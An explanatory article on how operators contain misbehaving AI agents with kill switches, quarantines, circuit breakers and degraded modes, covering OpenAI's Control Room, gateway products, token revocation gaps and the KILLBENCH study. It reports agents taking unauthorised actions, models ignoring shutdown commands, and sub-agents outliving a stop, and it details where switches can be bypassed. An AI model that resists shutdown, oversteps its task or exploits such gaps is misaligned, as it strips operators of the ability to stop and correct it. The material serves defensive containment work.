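# Kill switches, quarantines and circuit breakers for AI agents, and why operators should rehearse using them

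## What it means to contain an AI agent

An AI agent is an AI model joined to software that lets it take actions with tools, accounts and files over many steps. Where a chatbot would only reply to a refund request, an agent can look up the order, refund the money and email the customer. The agent's operator is the organisation that runs it and is responsible for it, whether or not that organisation built the model. Containment means that the operator limits the further harm a misbehaving agent can do, without waiting for anyone to find or fix the cause.

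Between July and October 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta disclosed roughly 30 cases of agents taking unauthorised actions in training or evaluation, about half of which reached an outside party. That count comes from TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an opinion piece by a co-founder of the security company Mitiga, whose own tally is above 80. Such cases are rare relative to the number of runs. One laboratory disclosed six in 141,006 evaluations, according to Lebanon24's *تحذير أميركي.. ماذا لو خرج الذكاء الاصطناعي عن السيطرة؟*, an Arabic summary of an article sponsored by the security company BeyondTrust. But when one occurs, the operator has to stop a running agent, which is harder than closing an ordinary program because an agent's parts are rarely all in one place.

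### From model output to outside effect

The core of an AI agent is a model that takes in text and produces text, a process engineers call inference. The harness is the software around the model that passes it information and carries out the actions it chooses. Tools are the functions the harness offers, such as querying a database or sending an email, and credentials are the passwords, keys and tokens that identify the agent to other services. Many harnesses also store notes, called memory, and feed them back to the model in later sessions. Some agents can start other agents and give them part of the work.

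Operators most easily lose track of an agent's credentials. Saul (2026), who manages the customer incident response team at Amazon Web Services, advises organisations to catalogue them before anything goes wrong: execution roles, service accounts, the keys that let one program call another, and the tokens that let an agent act for someone else. The list can get long. In a German product announcement, *KI-Agenten handeln über ihren Auftrag hinaus*, BeyondTrust reported that users who connected a coding agent to outside tool servers connected 4.35 on average, and one connected 36. The same agents requested 1.28 million commands from about 132,000 prompts in four weeks, nearly ten per prompt. BeyondTrust sells software for controlling such agents, and its customers may not be typical.

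Suppose an online shop runs an agent that handles refunds. A single refund passes through these steps, and at every step but the sixth the operator or its model provider can interrupt the agent:

1. The harness gathers the text the model will work from: the shop's instructions, the customer's message, the order record, notes from memory. The operator can set the harness to send nothing more.
2. The model runs on that text, often on an outside provider's computers. Whoever runs the inference can refuse the request, and without inference the agent can choose no further actions.
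3. The model's output contains a tool call, a piece of structured text that names the refund tool, the order and the amount. Nothing has happened outside the harness yet. The harness can discard the call or hold it until a person approves it.
4. The harness runs the tool, which sends a request over the network to the payment company. A gateway under the operator's control can block it.
5. The payment company checks the credential attached to the request. If someone has revoked that credential, the request fails, whichever machine it came from.
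6. The payment company moves the money, at once or later from a queue. The refund is now an in-flight action, one the agent has already sent to another system, and stopping the agent does not cancel it. Only the payment company can do that, if it offers cancellation at all.
7. The harness passes the result back to the model, perhaps writes a note to memory, and the round starts again. The operator can block the next round or keep the note out of memory.

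Interrupting the agent at step 1 or step 3 is easy and precise, but it depends on the harness still working as the operator built it. Revoking the credential at step 5 doesn't depend on the harness, but it is less precise because any other program that shares the credential also loses access.

### Containment among the other stages of a response

An operator who cuts the agent off at one of these points contains the problem but does not fix its cause. In the refund case, prevention would be a cap on what the agent may pay out without approval, and detection would be the alert that refunds look wrong. Containment is suspending the refund tool. Repair means finding and fixing whatever led the agent to pay, and recovery means reopening the service and correcting the accounts.

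The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards agency, arranges these stages in its guidance on computer incidents, SP 800-61. The third revision, *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025), sorts the work into six functions. Govern, Identify and Protect cover what an organisation does beforehand, from setting policy to putting safeguards in place. Detect, Respond and Recover cover the incident itself. The previous revision, from 2012, had a single phase for "containment, eradication and recovery", which the new one maps mainly onto Respond and Recover. Nelson and colleagues also dropped the idea of saving lessons until the end. They advise that staff should often share lessons immediately, because recovery now often takes weeks or months instead of a day or two.

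Containing a hacked computer usually starts with taking it off the network, which cuts off the intruder who was working through it. Disconnecting a machine that runs an agent stops the copy of the harness on that machine, but it does not stop a second agent that the first one started elsewhere, a job that the agent scheduled inside a cloud service, or any other process that holds a copy of the key. If a vendor hosts the agent, the operator may have no machine to disconnect.

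Participants at a NIST workshop in May 2026 said that isolating a single host may not prevent further unauthorised activity, because agents reach many tools and connected services, ExecutiveGov reported. They identified "authorization-scoped containment" as an area that needs work. This means setting limits based on what the agent has permission to do, wherever it runs. A recent leak at OpenCode, a company with a hosted coding service, illustrates the problem. The leak exposed some users' keys to outside AI providers, and users reported unauthorised charges of up to $1,700 in one night. According to Lebanon24, only the issuer can cancel such a key, at the request of an account holder who may not know that it has leaked.

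Operators have four main means of containment.

| Means | Trigger | What it cuts | What it preserves | Reversible? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kill switch | A command from a person or a supervising system | All of the agent's activity, by ending its process, its inference or its access | Logs and files already saved; unsaved working state may vanish | The operator can restart the agent but cannot get back lost state |
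| Quarantine | A responder's suspicion, or an alert | Links between everything else and the agent, with what it has touched | The agent's state, memory and files, for examination | Yes, by reconnecting after inspection |
| Circuit breaker | An automatic rule, when a measured quantity crosses a set limit | The activity the rule covers: one tool, one account or the whole agent | Usually the agent's state at the moment of the trip | Yes, by a reset |
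| Degraded mode | A person or a rule, often while the evidence is unclear | Some powers, such as writing, or acting without approval | The running agent and part of its service | Yes, by restoring the powers |

None of the four reverses an action already under way. They overlap because "circuit breaker" describes how containment starts, while the other names describe what form it takes. For example, a breaker triggered by the number of refunds might put the agent into read-only mode or end its process. A kill switch has to work without the agent's cooperation. A typed message asking the agent to stop does not qualify, since the model may produce another tool call anyway.

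### Control incidents and prompt injection

SP 800-61 is written for incidents that involve an attacker, and all seven sample incidents that Nelson and colleagues list begin with an attacker's action. *800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents* (Nelson, 2026), a set of slides from the May workshop, lists three roles AI can play in an incident: victim, deceiver, and force-multiplier for attacker or defender. An agent that goes wrong with no attacker present does not fit neatly into any of these roles. MeriTalk reported that NIST is considering a two-part update, with one part on cybersecurity incidents that involve AI and a possible second part on misuse, malfunction and unintended actions. NIST has set no deadline.

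NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) have named the missing category an "SI control incident", where SI stands for "super intelligence", the Trump administration's name for AI. The term appears in their *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), ten voluntary practices published on 16 October and meant mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents. In an SI control incident, one or more agents take "significant uninstructed actions that compromise explicit or implicit policies, controls, or security measures" that the operator imposed to define the scope of the task or to ensure human oversight. An action is uninstructed when neither the operator nor any adversarial source directed the agent to take it.

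The word "implicit" widens the definition considerably. Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker* describes a purchasing agent that may compare offers but has no permission to place an order. The agent would exceed its task by buying something, even if it had a working account at the supplier. National Law Review lists the agencies' own examples, which include unauthorised payments, messages to outsiders and movement of physical machinery. The agencies also define a near-miss as an event that stopped short of a control incident but carried a foreseeable or imminent risk of one.

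The definition excludes actions caused by prompt injection, in which someone places hostile instructions in something an agent reads, such as a web page or an email. The agencies treat these actions as instructed, because an adversary directed them. They treat the actions of a deliberately backdoored model the same way.

The distinction is clear in theory, but the logs may not show it. Suppose the shop's agent has paid a refund that the shop didn't owe. The customer's email may have contained hidden instructions to pay, or the agent may have skipped the check on the order, without being told to, to close the request sooner. In both cases, the payment company's log shows a valid credential and a $40 refund.

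The agent's own records may not settle the matter quickly either. According to a Center for Internet Security report summarised in Help Net Security's *Prompt injection tags along as GenAI enters daily government use* (2026), language models do not separate instructions from other data. Nothing in the model therefore marks which sentences came from the operator and which from an attacker. Injected text can also stay in an agent's database across sessions, so the email that carried it may have arrived a week earlier. Rerunning the agent may not help, since it can produce different output under similar conditions. A responder could ask the agent why it paid, but would need to check the answer against other records.

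The BeyondTrust expert whose article Lebanon24 summarised objects to the exclusion because investigators usually don't know the cause during an incident and have to work from an identity, a set of permissions and a log of actions. That is a good reason not to use the definition as a test in the first hour, but a weaker objection to the definition itself, because the two causes need different repairs. The developer has to look at the model and its training if the agent departed from its task unprompted, but has to find the hostile email if the agent was obeying one.

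The cause also affects how far containment should reach. If the cause is a poisoned document, every agent that reads it is at risk, whatever model it runs on. If the cause is the model, other agents built on it are at risk. Both groups are suspect until the responder knows the cause.

### Time to contain

Time to contain runs from the first harmful action until no further harmful action is possible. It has three parts:

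time to contain = detection time + decision time + control time

Detection time ends when a person or a monitor notices the problem. Decision time ends when a person or a rule orders the cut. Control time is how long the cut then takes to work, which can be longer than operators expect. tianpan.co's *The Kill Switch With a Latency Budget Your Incident Never Met*, an engineer's blog post, traces a stop command sent as a settings change. The command takes about 0.2 seconds to reach the control system and one to three seconds to reach copies in other regions. A cache may then serve the old setting for 30 to 60 seconds, and the application may check for changes only once a minute. The worst-case total is about two minutes. These are round figures for illustration, but an operator can measure the same delays in its own system.

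The harm done by the end is then roughly:

further harm ≈ time to contain × rate of harm + in-flight actions

Some invented numbers for the shop show how the terms compare. At 2 p.m. the first wrong refund reaches a customer's account, and from then on six arrive every minute, at $40 each. A bookkeeper notices after 20 minutes. The engineer on duty spends 10 minutes finding someone willing to close the refund service, and the stop command takes 2 minutes to work. By then, 32 minutes have passed and 192 refunds have reached customers. Another 15 that the payment company has accepted but not yet paid out also go through. The total is 207 refunds, or $8,280.

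An instant kill switch would have saved the shop only 12 of those refunds, because people spent nearly all the time noticing the problem and deciding what to do. If an automatic rule instead triggered the same slow stop command after two minutes, without anyone's permission, the time to contain would fall to 4 minutes and the total to 39 refunds, including the 15 in flight. The in-flight share would rise from 7% to 38% of the total, making it worthwhile to call the payment company early.

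Multiplying the rate of harm by the time to contain assumes that the rate is steady, but an agent's rate can change. An agent that starts other agents may do more harm each minute, and it isn't contained until all of them have stopped. Workshop participants warned that agent failures may unfold faster than human responders can react, according to MeriTalk. If an agent deletes the only copy of a database, it does all its harm in one action, so containment comes too late. The operator has to prevent such harm instead, for instance by having the harness hold every deletion until a person approves it.

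## Kill switches and what they stop

Engineers built kill switches long before AI. Lee, Kim and Park (2025), in *Can We Stop Malicious AI?*, compare a kill switch for AI with emergency-stop buttons, the rods that shut down a nuclear reactor, and dead-man's controls, which halt a machine when the person holding them lets go. All of these work from outside the process they halt.

Windows Central's *Elon Musk "concerned" by ChatGPT ignoring 7 shutdown commands in a row* (2025) reports that some AI models did not always comply with shutdown instructions in tests, so a kill switch must work without the agent's cooperation. A typed request to stop is therefore not a kill switch, and neither is a stop routine that the agent can edit or that runs only when the agent calls it.

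No single switch fully stops an AI agent. Companies can turn off individual servers, but powerful AI systems run across many computers, according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026). An operator usually has several partial switches and has to decide how abruptly to stop the agent and at which point to cut it off.

### Immediate stops, controlled stops and pauses

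IEC 60204-1, the international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, sorts stops into three categories. A category 0 stop cuts power to the moving parts immediately, so they come to rest without control. A category 1 stop uses the power to bring the parts to a controlled halt and then cuts it. A category 2 stop also brings them to a controlled halt but leaves the power on. ISO 13850, the standard for emergency stops, accepts only categories 0 and 1.

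An agent's closest equivalent to power is inference, together with the credentials and connections that give the model's output an effect. A category 0 stop of the shop's refund agent would end its process and refuse it further inference, whatever it was doing. This is quick but can leave work half finished. If the stop comes after the payment company has accepted a refund but before the harness has marked the order as refunded, the next person to open the order sees a refund still owing and pays it again. The shop can guard against this by attaching a unique reference to every refund, if the payment company rejects repeated references.

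In a category 1 stop, the harness would take no new requests, wait for replies to the calls it had already sent and record which refunds went through. It would lose its inference and credentials only after finishing these steps. Ordinary program code has to carry them out, because asking the model to do it would give a misbehaving agent another turn. The procedure also needs a deadline, perhaps 30 seconds, after which inference and credentials are cut even if the steps are unfinished. Otherwise a payment company that never replied could delay the stop indefinitely.

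A category 2 stop is a pause. The harness freezes before its next step, while the process, memory and credentials stay as they are. This suits a short check by a person and preserves the agent's working state for examination. It isn't a kill switch, because a single command or bug could let the agent resume with all its powers.

The choice between categories 0 and 1 depends on whether a few more seconds of activity or a half-finished task would do more harm. An agent that is deleting customer files calls for category 0. If an agent is halfway through moving those files between two databases, a sudden stop may leave some of them in neither, so category 1 may be safer unless the move itself is the problem.

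ISO 13850 also requires that resetting an emergency stop only allow someone to start the machine, not start it automatically. Agents need the same rule, because many programs automatically retry failed requests. If the shop blocks 50 refund calls and lifts the block an hour later, the retries may issue all 50 refunds unless someone clears the queue first.

### Where a switch can act

The operator or its model provider can place a switch at six points between the model and the outside world. Two of these points are the model gateway, a server that passes an agent's requests to one or more models, and the tool gateway, which passes the agent's tool calls to other services. The speeds below are rough, and an operator would have to measure its own.

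| Where the switch acts | What it stops | What keeps running | How fast it works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inference | New model output for the agent | The harness, and tool calls the model has already chosen | Seconds, longer if the system stores permissions |
| Model gateway | Model output that the agent requests through the gateway | The harness, and any model the agent reaches by another route | From the next request, once the gateway has the new rule |
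| Tool gateway | Tool calls that pass through the gateway | The model, and tools the agent reaches directly | From the next call, once the gateway has the new rule |
| Credentials | New logins, and requests that the service checks against current records | Sessions with unexpired tokens, and other credentials the agent holds | From seconds to the lifetime of a token |
| Network | Traffic between the agent's machine and the rest of the network | Programs on that machine, and work the agent started elsewhere | Seconds for new connections; open ones may last longer |
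| Host | Programs on one machine | Work on other machines and in cloud services | Seconds, unless other software restarts the program |

Cutting inference doesn't cancel actions the model has already ordered. If its last output requested ten refunds, a harness that is still running can pay all ten. Cutting the tool gateway blocks those refunds, but the model keeps producing output and may call a tool that doesn't go through the gateway. An operator who can make both cuts at once should do so.

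Ending the program on its host, seemingly the most direct method, also requires the operator to disable automatic restarts, because server software often restarts a program that has died and a deliberate stop can look like a crash. The hardware may also be a problem. In a 2025 speech reported in TechRadar's *'The models are really devious'*, Richard Ho, OpenAI's head of hardware, argued for building kill switches into the hardware. He said that much safety work happens in software and assumes that the operator can turn off the machine it runs on.

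### Why a revoked account may keep working

Credentials look like a fast place to cut, because an administrator can disable an account in seconds. Many services, however, don't check the account each time they receive a request. They check an access token, a signed piece of data that names the agent, lists what it may do and gives an expiry time. The sequence runs as follows:

1. The agent proves its identity to a login server, which issues the token.
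2. The agent attaches the token to each request it sends to a service.
3. The service checks the signature and the expiry time, without contacting the login server.
4. The operator disables the account, and the login server refuses to issue any more tokens.
5. The agent sends another request with the old token. The signature is genuine and the expiry time has not passed, so the service accepts it.

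This arrangement is fast, and it lets services keep working when the login server is down. But the agent may keep its access until its token expires, commonly an hour after it was issued. At 20 tool calls a minute, an agent with a fresh one-hour token could make 1,200 more calls after the operator disabled its account. If the operator disabled the account at a random moment in the token's life, the average would be 600.

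Shorter tokens narrow the gap. A five-minute token would allow at most 100 calls, but the login server would have to issue twelve times as many tokens. A service can instead query the login server on every request. This closes almost the whole gap, but it slows each request, and the service stops working when the login server fails. A gateway can also keep a list of blocked agents and refuse them even if their tokens are still valid. With any of these remedies, the operator must also cancel the refresh token, a longer-lived credential that an agent can exchange for new access tokens.

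### OpenAI's Control Room

The most detailed public description of a kill switch at the inference point comes from OpenAI, which announced a system called Control Room on 9 November 2026. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that tracks every job using a model on the company's research infrastructure and can stop any of them. The jobs include training experiments, evaluations and data processing. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Develops AI Kill Switch For Rogue Models* (2026) sets out the sequence:

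1. A researcher starts a job. Its code registers with Control Room and requests an identifier, which ties the job to an approved safety case, a documented argument that it is safe to run.
2. Control Room records the job and returns the identifier.
3. The job attaches the identifier to every request for model output.
4. Before producing any output, the inference engine, which runs the model, checks with Control Room that the job still has permission. If it does, the engine runs the model and returns the result.
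5. When a person or a monitoring system orders a stop, Control Room marks the identifier as stopped.
6. The job's program keeps running and may request more output. The engine checks again, receives a denial and refuses the request.

Diario TI's *OpenAI ya puede cortar en 35 segundos cualquier experimento con sus modelos* explains that one job may use several models on several engines, and one engine may serve several jobs. Because the stop applies to a job's identifier, it reaches every engine the job uses without stopping other jobs on those engines.

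OpenAI put the switch at the inference layer because many researchers write the job code and change it often. A safeguard in the job code would depend on all of them keeping it intact. Inference passes through far fewer code paths, which are centrally managed, according to Raj (2026) in *Stopped in 35 secs*. Someone could still bypass the switch by starting an engine that never checks with Control Room. OpenAI continuously sweeps for such engines, whether they result from accident or malice, Diario TI reported.

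A stop takes effect within 35 seconds. OpenAI attributes the delay to a cache, which stores recent permissions so that Control Room doesn't have to handle every request. An engine that received permission just before the stop order can keep using it until it expires. At 20 tool calls a minute, 35 seconds allows about 12 more calls. OpenAI is trying to eliminate the delay.

Control Room is also fail-closed. If it goes down, through a fault or because someone has disabled it, engines deny all inference requests until it works again, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI’s new kill switch can stop ‘rogue’ AI models in 35 seconds*. An agent that disabled the switch would therefore cut off its own inference. However, an ordinary outage also halts every job the rule covers, which a research laboratory can tolerate more easily than a business with customers waiting. At the time of the announcement,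 the rule covered all research jobs on OpenAI's most advanced models, and the company expected to extend it to its other research jobs within days.

The 35 seconds cover only the control time, the last of the three parts of time to contain. The clock starts when Control Room receives the order, and OpenAI did not state how long an order takes to arrive after a monitor or a person notices a problem. That wait can be much longer than the control time. In September 2026, OpenAI took two and a half hours to stop a training run after its monitor raised an alert, according to Diario TI. At 20 calls a minute, an agent could make 3,000 calls in that time, compared with 12 in 35 seconds. Control Room may shorten the wait if monitors send stop orders themselves, but it doesn't reduce the time people take to decide whether to stop an agent.

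After the stop, the job's program can still carry out tool calls it had already received and run scripts that need no model. Control Room does not undo what the agent has already done. It covers only OpenAI's research systems. The company considers its customer platform centralised enough to shut models down quickly by other means, but did not say how long that would take.

All of these figures come from OpenAI. The company has published no independent test results, and it has not disclosed how often it has used Control Room or how many false alerts led to a stop, according to CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research*. The number of false stops matters because staff who have seen a switch halt good experiments may hesitate to use it.

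### What two commercial products cut

OpenAI can refuse inference because it runs its own models. A company that rents a model can put its kill switch at a gateway instead, and software vendors now sell products for this.

MuleSoft, which sells software for connecting business systems, offers a switch that blocks an agent at the gateways ("model proxies") through which agents reach models. MuleSoft's *Detect and Contain Rogue Agents* describes one policy that inspects traffic and flags suspicious behaviour, and another that blocks a flagged agent after a person reviews and confirms the case. The gateway checks the identity in an agent's token against a blocklist, so it can refuse an agent even if its token hasn't expired. An administrator can later restore access. MuleSoft calls this "quarantine", but it is closer to a kill switch because it cuts off the agent without isolating the files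 and systems the agent has touched.

The documentation also shows how easily such a switch can fail to stop an agent. It works only at proxies where someone has applied the blocking policy, so an agent that can reach a model through an unprotected proxy keeps running. Both policies must read the agent's identity from the same field of the token, or the blocked identity won't match the flagged one. If the administrator sets no detection rules, the first policy lets everything through and flags nothing. By default, it waits an hour before repeating an alert about the same agent and the same kind of behaviour, so a responder who overlooks the first alert may not get another in time. MuleSoft claims the block works "instantly", but its documentation gives no measured time.

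CrowdStrike (2026), a cybersecurity company, presents its AI Kill Switch as a quick way to control agents' access to models. Its press release says administrators will also be able to end an agent where it runs, prevent it from restarting on chosen machines and cut off its access to the company network. The block on restarting would deal with software that revives a dead program. But CrowdStrike says the product stops agents "first at the Gateway, and soon on the endpoint", meaning a machine such as a laptop or a server. In early November 2026, customers could block model access through a gateway, while CrowdStrike was still developing the controls for endpoints, cloud systems, identities, apps and browsers, according to EconoTimes' *CrowdStrike Launches AI Kill Switch as Wider Agent Controls Remain in Development* (2026).

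For now, the two products therefore do much the same thing: they cut off an agent's access to models through a gateway when a person orders it. CrowdStrike plans to extend its kill switch to the machine and the network. Neither company claims its product can recall a payment the agent has already sent. Some rivals cut off other kinds of access. Straiker's product, for example, can also revoke an agent's access to particular tools and data, according to TechRadar's *CrowdStrike launches 'AI kill switch' it claims can stop rogue agents*.

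Ariel Parnes, a co-founder of the security company Mitiga, objected in Cybernews' *CrowdStrike says it’s now able to shut down rogue AI agents* that stopping an agent is easier than knowing in time which one to stop and proving afterwards what it did. Mitiga's business is detecting and investigating attacks, so Parnes stands to gain from this argument, but the refund example supports him, since an instant switch would have prevented only 12 of the 207 wrong refunds.

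### Payments, scheduled jobs and sub-agents

A switch can work as intended and still leave harm under way, most plainly with payments. To ask the payment company to cancel refunds still being processed, the shop needs a list of those the agent has sent, with their reference numbers. The shop could instead arrange beforehand to hold each refund for ten minutes before sending it. At six refunds a minute, about 60 would be waiting when someone pressed the switch, and the shop could discard the bad ones. Honest customers would wait ten minutes longer for their money. That delay matters little for a refund but might matter for a stock trade.

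Scheduled jobs are harder to find. An agent may have set up a script that runs every night in a cloud service with its own credentials. If the script doesn't use a model, cutting inference has no effect on it. Something else can also restart the agent. If every new customer email starts a run of the shop's agent, an engineer who ends the current run stops the agent only until the next email arrives. The engineer also has to disable the trigger and then check the scheduling services for anything the agent created.

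Stopping an agent is harder when it has started others. If the shop's agent starts three others and each of those starts four, 16 agents are running, and ending the first leaves 15. Control Room would stop all 16 if they ran on its engines under one job identifier, but it would not stop a sub-agent that used another company's model.

*Distributional AGI Safety* (2025), a paper on the risks of many agents working together, proposes tracking delegated work so that an operator can interrupt all of it and safely resume it. Every new agent could, for example, carry the identifier of the agent that started it, so that the operator could trace the whole tree from the first agent down. The operator should block the creation of new agents before stopping the existing ones. Otherwise, an agent that has not yet received the stop order could start a replacement for one that has.

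Each agent would also have to save a record of the steps it had completed, or it might pay the same refund twice after resuming. The scheme depends on every platform keeping the records. If a vendor's platform drops the identifier, its agents no longer appear in the tree, and the shop's best remaining option is to revoke any credentials it lent them.

A company that hosts a model can refuse to serve it to anyone, but the developer has no switch for copies that people have downloaded and run on their own machines. An order under the AI Kill Switch Act, a bill described in the Office of Congressman Ted Lieu's *Lawmakers push for AI 'kill switch' after OpenAI models go rogue* (2026), would also be hard to enforce against a copy whose location the government didn't know.

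### Stopping someone else's agent

When someone else's agent attacks a website, the site's owner can't end the agent's process or cut off its inference. The owner can try to block the traffic, and also controls the pages that the agent reads. Lee and colleagues built a benchmark called KILLBENCH to test whether text in a web page can halt an agent in the middle of a harmful task. They call such text an external kill switch, though strictly speaking it isn't one, because it works only if the model follows it.

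The benchmark contains 550 harmful requests in eight categories, such as harassment, misinformation and the collection of personal data, all on test websites. Lee and colleagues put the text on the second page of every run, so each agent that hadn't already refused the task would receive it. They counted a halt only if the agent stopped as soon as it reached the text, before doing anything harmful. They tried four texts. The first was a hand-written instruction to stop, and the second was a notice citing computer-misuse laws. The third was a string of characters that an algorithm had optimised against a single small model. The fourth, AutoGuard, came from an automated search for text that would lead many models to treat their task as illegitimate.

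They also ran each text on 250 legitimate tasks, to see whether it would stop agents that were doing nothing wrong.

| Text in the page | Harmful runs halted, average | Legitimate tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | n/a | 78.7% |
| AutoGuard | 47.1% | 22.0% |
| Hand-written instruction | 46.3% | 0.8% |
| Legal notice | 22.6% | 1.6% |
| Optimised string | 3.7% | 48.4% |

The halting rates exclude runs in which the agent refused before reaching the text. They average over several models and types of agent, whereas the figures for legitimate tasks come from GPT-5.2 alone. Even so, the two most effective texts in the table stopped fewer than half of the harmful runs and prevented most of the legitimate work. The hand-written instruction halted almost any agent that read it, whatever its task, at least on GPT-5.2. The optimised string let more legitimate tasks continue only because it rarely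 halted any agent.

Results also varied widely around the averages. AutoGuard halted 98% of runs by agents that used the model Grok-4.3 and could view images of the page. For agents using Gemma4, the average across all four texts was 9%. When Lee and colleagues told agents in advance to ignore such signals, AutoGuard halted 16% of runs and the hand-written instruction halted 8%. A malicious operator who knew of the method would give an agent the same warning. With a model whose safety training had been removed, AutoGuard still halted 39% of runs, but the legal notice halted almost none.

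Lee and colleagues suggest placing the text only where most of the harm happens, such as account settings, payment pages and bulk data export tools, to limit the damage to legitimate agents. This would make sense for an export page that no customer's agent has any reason to open, but a shop that welcomes orders from agents would turn away customers if it put the text on its payment page.

Real halting rates would probably be lower than those Lee and colleagues measured, since an agent may never open the page, or may read it in a form that leaves out the text meant to stop it. They ran each combination only once, tested only web-browsing agents and did not check whether halting an agent ultimately prevented the harm. Newer models may also respond differently. The method uses the same channel as prompt injection, so it becomes less likely to work as developers make agents better at ignoring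 commands hidden in web pages.

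## Quarantine of agents and what they have touched

A kill switch stops an agent but does nothing about what the agent has left behind. The refund agent may have saved a note that other agents will read tomorrow, and ending its process may erase the working state that would show why it went wrong. In a quarantine, the operator isolates the agent and everything it may have affected from other systems, and preserves it all for examination.

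A sandbox also isolates an agent, but the operator sets it up before the agent starts work and decides then what the agent may reach. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) proposes a sandbox for whole markets of agents, which would reach outside data only through vetted gateways. A responder who quarantines an agent has to find out what it has already reached. Pausing an agent leaves its connections in place, so other programs can still read its files.

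### The AWS sequence

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, publishes a quarantine procedure for agents. AWS's *AGENTSEC07-BP04 Behavioral anomaly detection and agent containment* gives three steps, which software can carry out when an alarm passes a set severity:

1. Copy the agent's current memory, active sessions and pending operations to separate storage.
2. Attach a policy that denies every action to the agent's role, the cloud identity that carries its permissions. Keep the role itself.
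3. Notify the workflows that depend on the agent, so that they switch to a safe fallback.

For the shop, the copy would include the customer messages the agent was handling and the refunds it had prepared but not sent. After the third step, the returns workflow would queue new requests for staff instead of repeatedly calling an agent that can't answer.

The snapshot comes first because running state is the easiest evidence to lose. Once the policy takes effect, the agent's calls to the cloud fail, and the agent may overwrite its earlier notes with confused ones about the errors. The policy could also block the snapshot if the copying program runs under the agent's role. The notice can come last because it protects the service and doesn't stop the agent, so cutting off the agent's access should not wait for the notice to be delivered.

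The deny policy blocks requests made with old tokens, because AWS checks a role's permissions on each request. Keeping the role preserves a record of what the agent was allowed to do. AWS warns against stopping the agent's process without revoking its credentials, because the agent could restart with the same identity and permissions.

A deny-all policy can block more than the responder intends and still leave some of the agent's access in place. AWS says that on AgentCore Runtime, its hosting service for agents, one role's permissions apply to all the agent's operations, and the runtime's settings can't narrow them for a single run. Denying that role therefore stops the agent for every customer, even if only one conversation went wrong. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, points out that the service's code interpreter, which runs code for the agent, has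 a separate role. The responder must deny that role too. Neither policy affects a key issued by the payment company, so the shop must cancel that key with the payment company.

Taking the snapshot before cutting access also lets the agent keep working during the copy. At six refunds a minute, a 90-second copy would allow nine more refunds, or $360, which may be acceptable in exchange for the evidence. An agent that is deleting customer files could do far more damage in that time. If the platform can freeze a process, the responder should freeze it, copy its state and then deny the role. Otherwise the responder can block the harmful tool at a gateway before taking the copy. If neither is possible and the harm is irreversible, it is better to cut access first, even though some evidence may be lost. Like a controlled stop, the snapshot needs a deadline, perhaps 15 seconds.

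### What to isolate besides the agent

| What the agent touched | How it could cause harm later | How to isolate it |
|---|---|---|
| Stored memory | Another agent, or the same one after a restart, acts on a bad note | Block agents from reading notes saved since the trouble began |
| Shared files | People and programs rely on altered contents | Restrict access to responders and keep the altered versions |
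| Queues | Jobs run after the agent has stopped | Hold the jobs without deleting them |
| Code it wrote | The code runs later under another identity | Block its release and disable scheduled runs |
| Credentials it could read | Anyone holding a copy can use them | Replace them, including those with no sign of use |
| Agents that received its messages | They act on the messages or pass them on | Suspend their power to pay, write or send while checking them |

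Marking a bad note as invalid may not isolate it. Shen, Toyoda and Leung (2026), in *Revoked but Still Authoritative*, tested five memory systems by giving each an outdated rule and its replacement. Two systems returned both rules to the agent and ranked the outdated one first, though one of them did so only with its default filter switched off. Agents took the unsafe action in more than 40% of trials. A responder therefore needs to confirm that agents can no longer retrieve a quarantined note.

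Agents can also be connected in ways nobody planned. *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (Wu, Ying and colleagues, 2026) examined 14 public set-ups for testing agents. In one, two supposedly separate runs could exchange data over a network they shared by default. Disabling the receiving run's network closed the path. A diagram of the intended connections between agents is therefore a poor guide to where a quarantine should end.

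### Tracing exposure through the logs

Suppose the shop runs six agents, and the refund agent goes wrong after opening a hostile email at 14:00. A responder combines the logs of messages, files and memory, sorts the entries by time and reads them in order. An agent counts as exposed once it opens the email, receives a message from an exposed agent or reads something an exposed agent has written.

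| Time | Log entry | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| 13:50 | Refund agent messages stock agent | No exposure; the email has not arrived |
| 14:00 | Refund agent opens the email | Refund agent exposed |
| 14:05 | Refund agent saves a note to shared memory | Note suspect |
| 14:08 | Support agent messages marketing agent | No exposure; support agent has not read the note |
| 14:10 | Support agent reads the note | Support agent exposed |
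| 14:15 | Support agent messages accounts agent | Accounts agent exposed |
| 14:20 | Accounts agent saves a spreadsheet | Spreadsheet suspect |
| 14:25 | Reporting agent opens the spreadsheet | Reporting agent exposed |
| 14:30 | Stock agent opens the same email | Stock agent exposed |

Only the marketing agent is clear, and a responder who followed every link but ignored the times would have quarantined it too. Following only the refund agent's messages and notes would have missed the stock agent, which found the email on its own. Responders therefore have to trace back to the source as well as forward from the first agent that misbehaved.

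Gaps in the logs make the quarantine larger. If the memory store records which agents write notes but not which agents read them, the responder has to treat every agent with access since 14:05 as exposed. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of ways to trace agents' actions to their causes, recommends recording which message passed on a failure and which agent and step were responsible. An outside vendor may hold some of these records. ExecutiveGov reported that participants at NIST's May workshop discussed contract terms requiring vendors to supply evidence after an incident.

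The starting time may also be uncertain. If nobody knows what made the refund agent misbehave, the responder has to start from the last time it clearly behaved properly. Moving the start back by a day might add dozens of agents to the list, most of them harmless.

### How readily agents pass on bad behaviour

An exposed agent may ignore what it received, so the responder needs to know roughly how often exposure leads to harm. Wu and colleagues tested this in 20 simulated workplace scenarios. On ordinary tasks, agents using four model set-ups took a prohibited action in 0–5% of runs. When they had to continue unsafe work that another agent had apparently begun, they did so in 40–95% of runs. One model, GLM-5.3, carried out 20% of the harmful requests it received directly but 55% of those it inherited as work in progress. A good record on ordinary tasks is therefore a weak reason to leave an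 exposed agent out of a quarantine. But the study ran each scenario only once per condition, and the unsafe work came from a modified model, so messages between real agents may be less persuasive.

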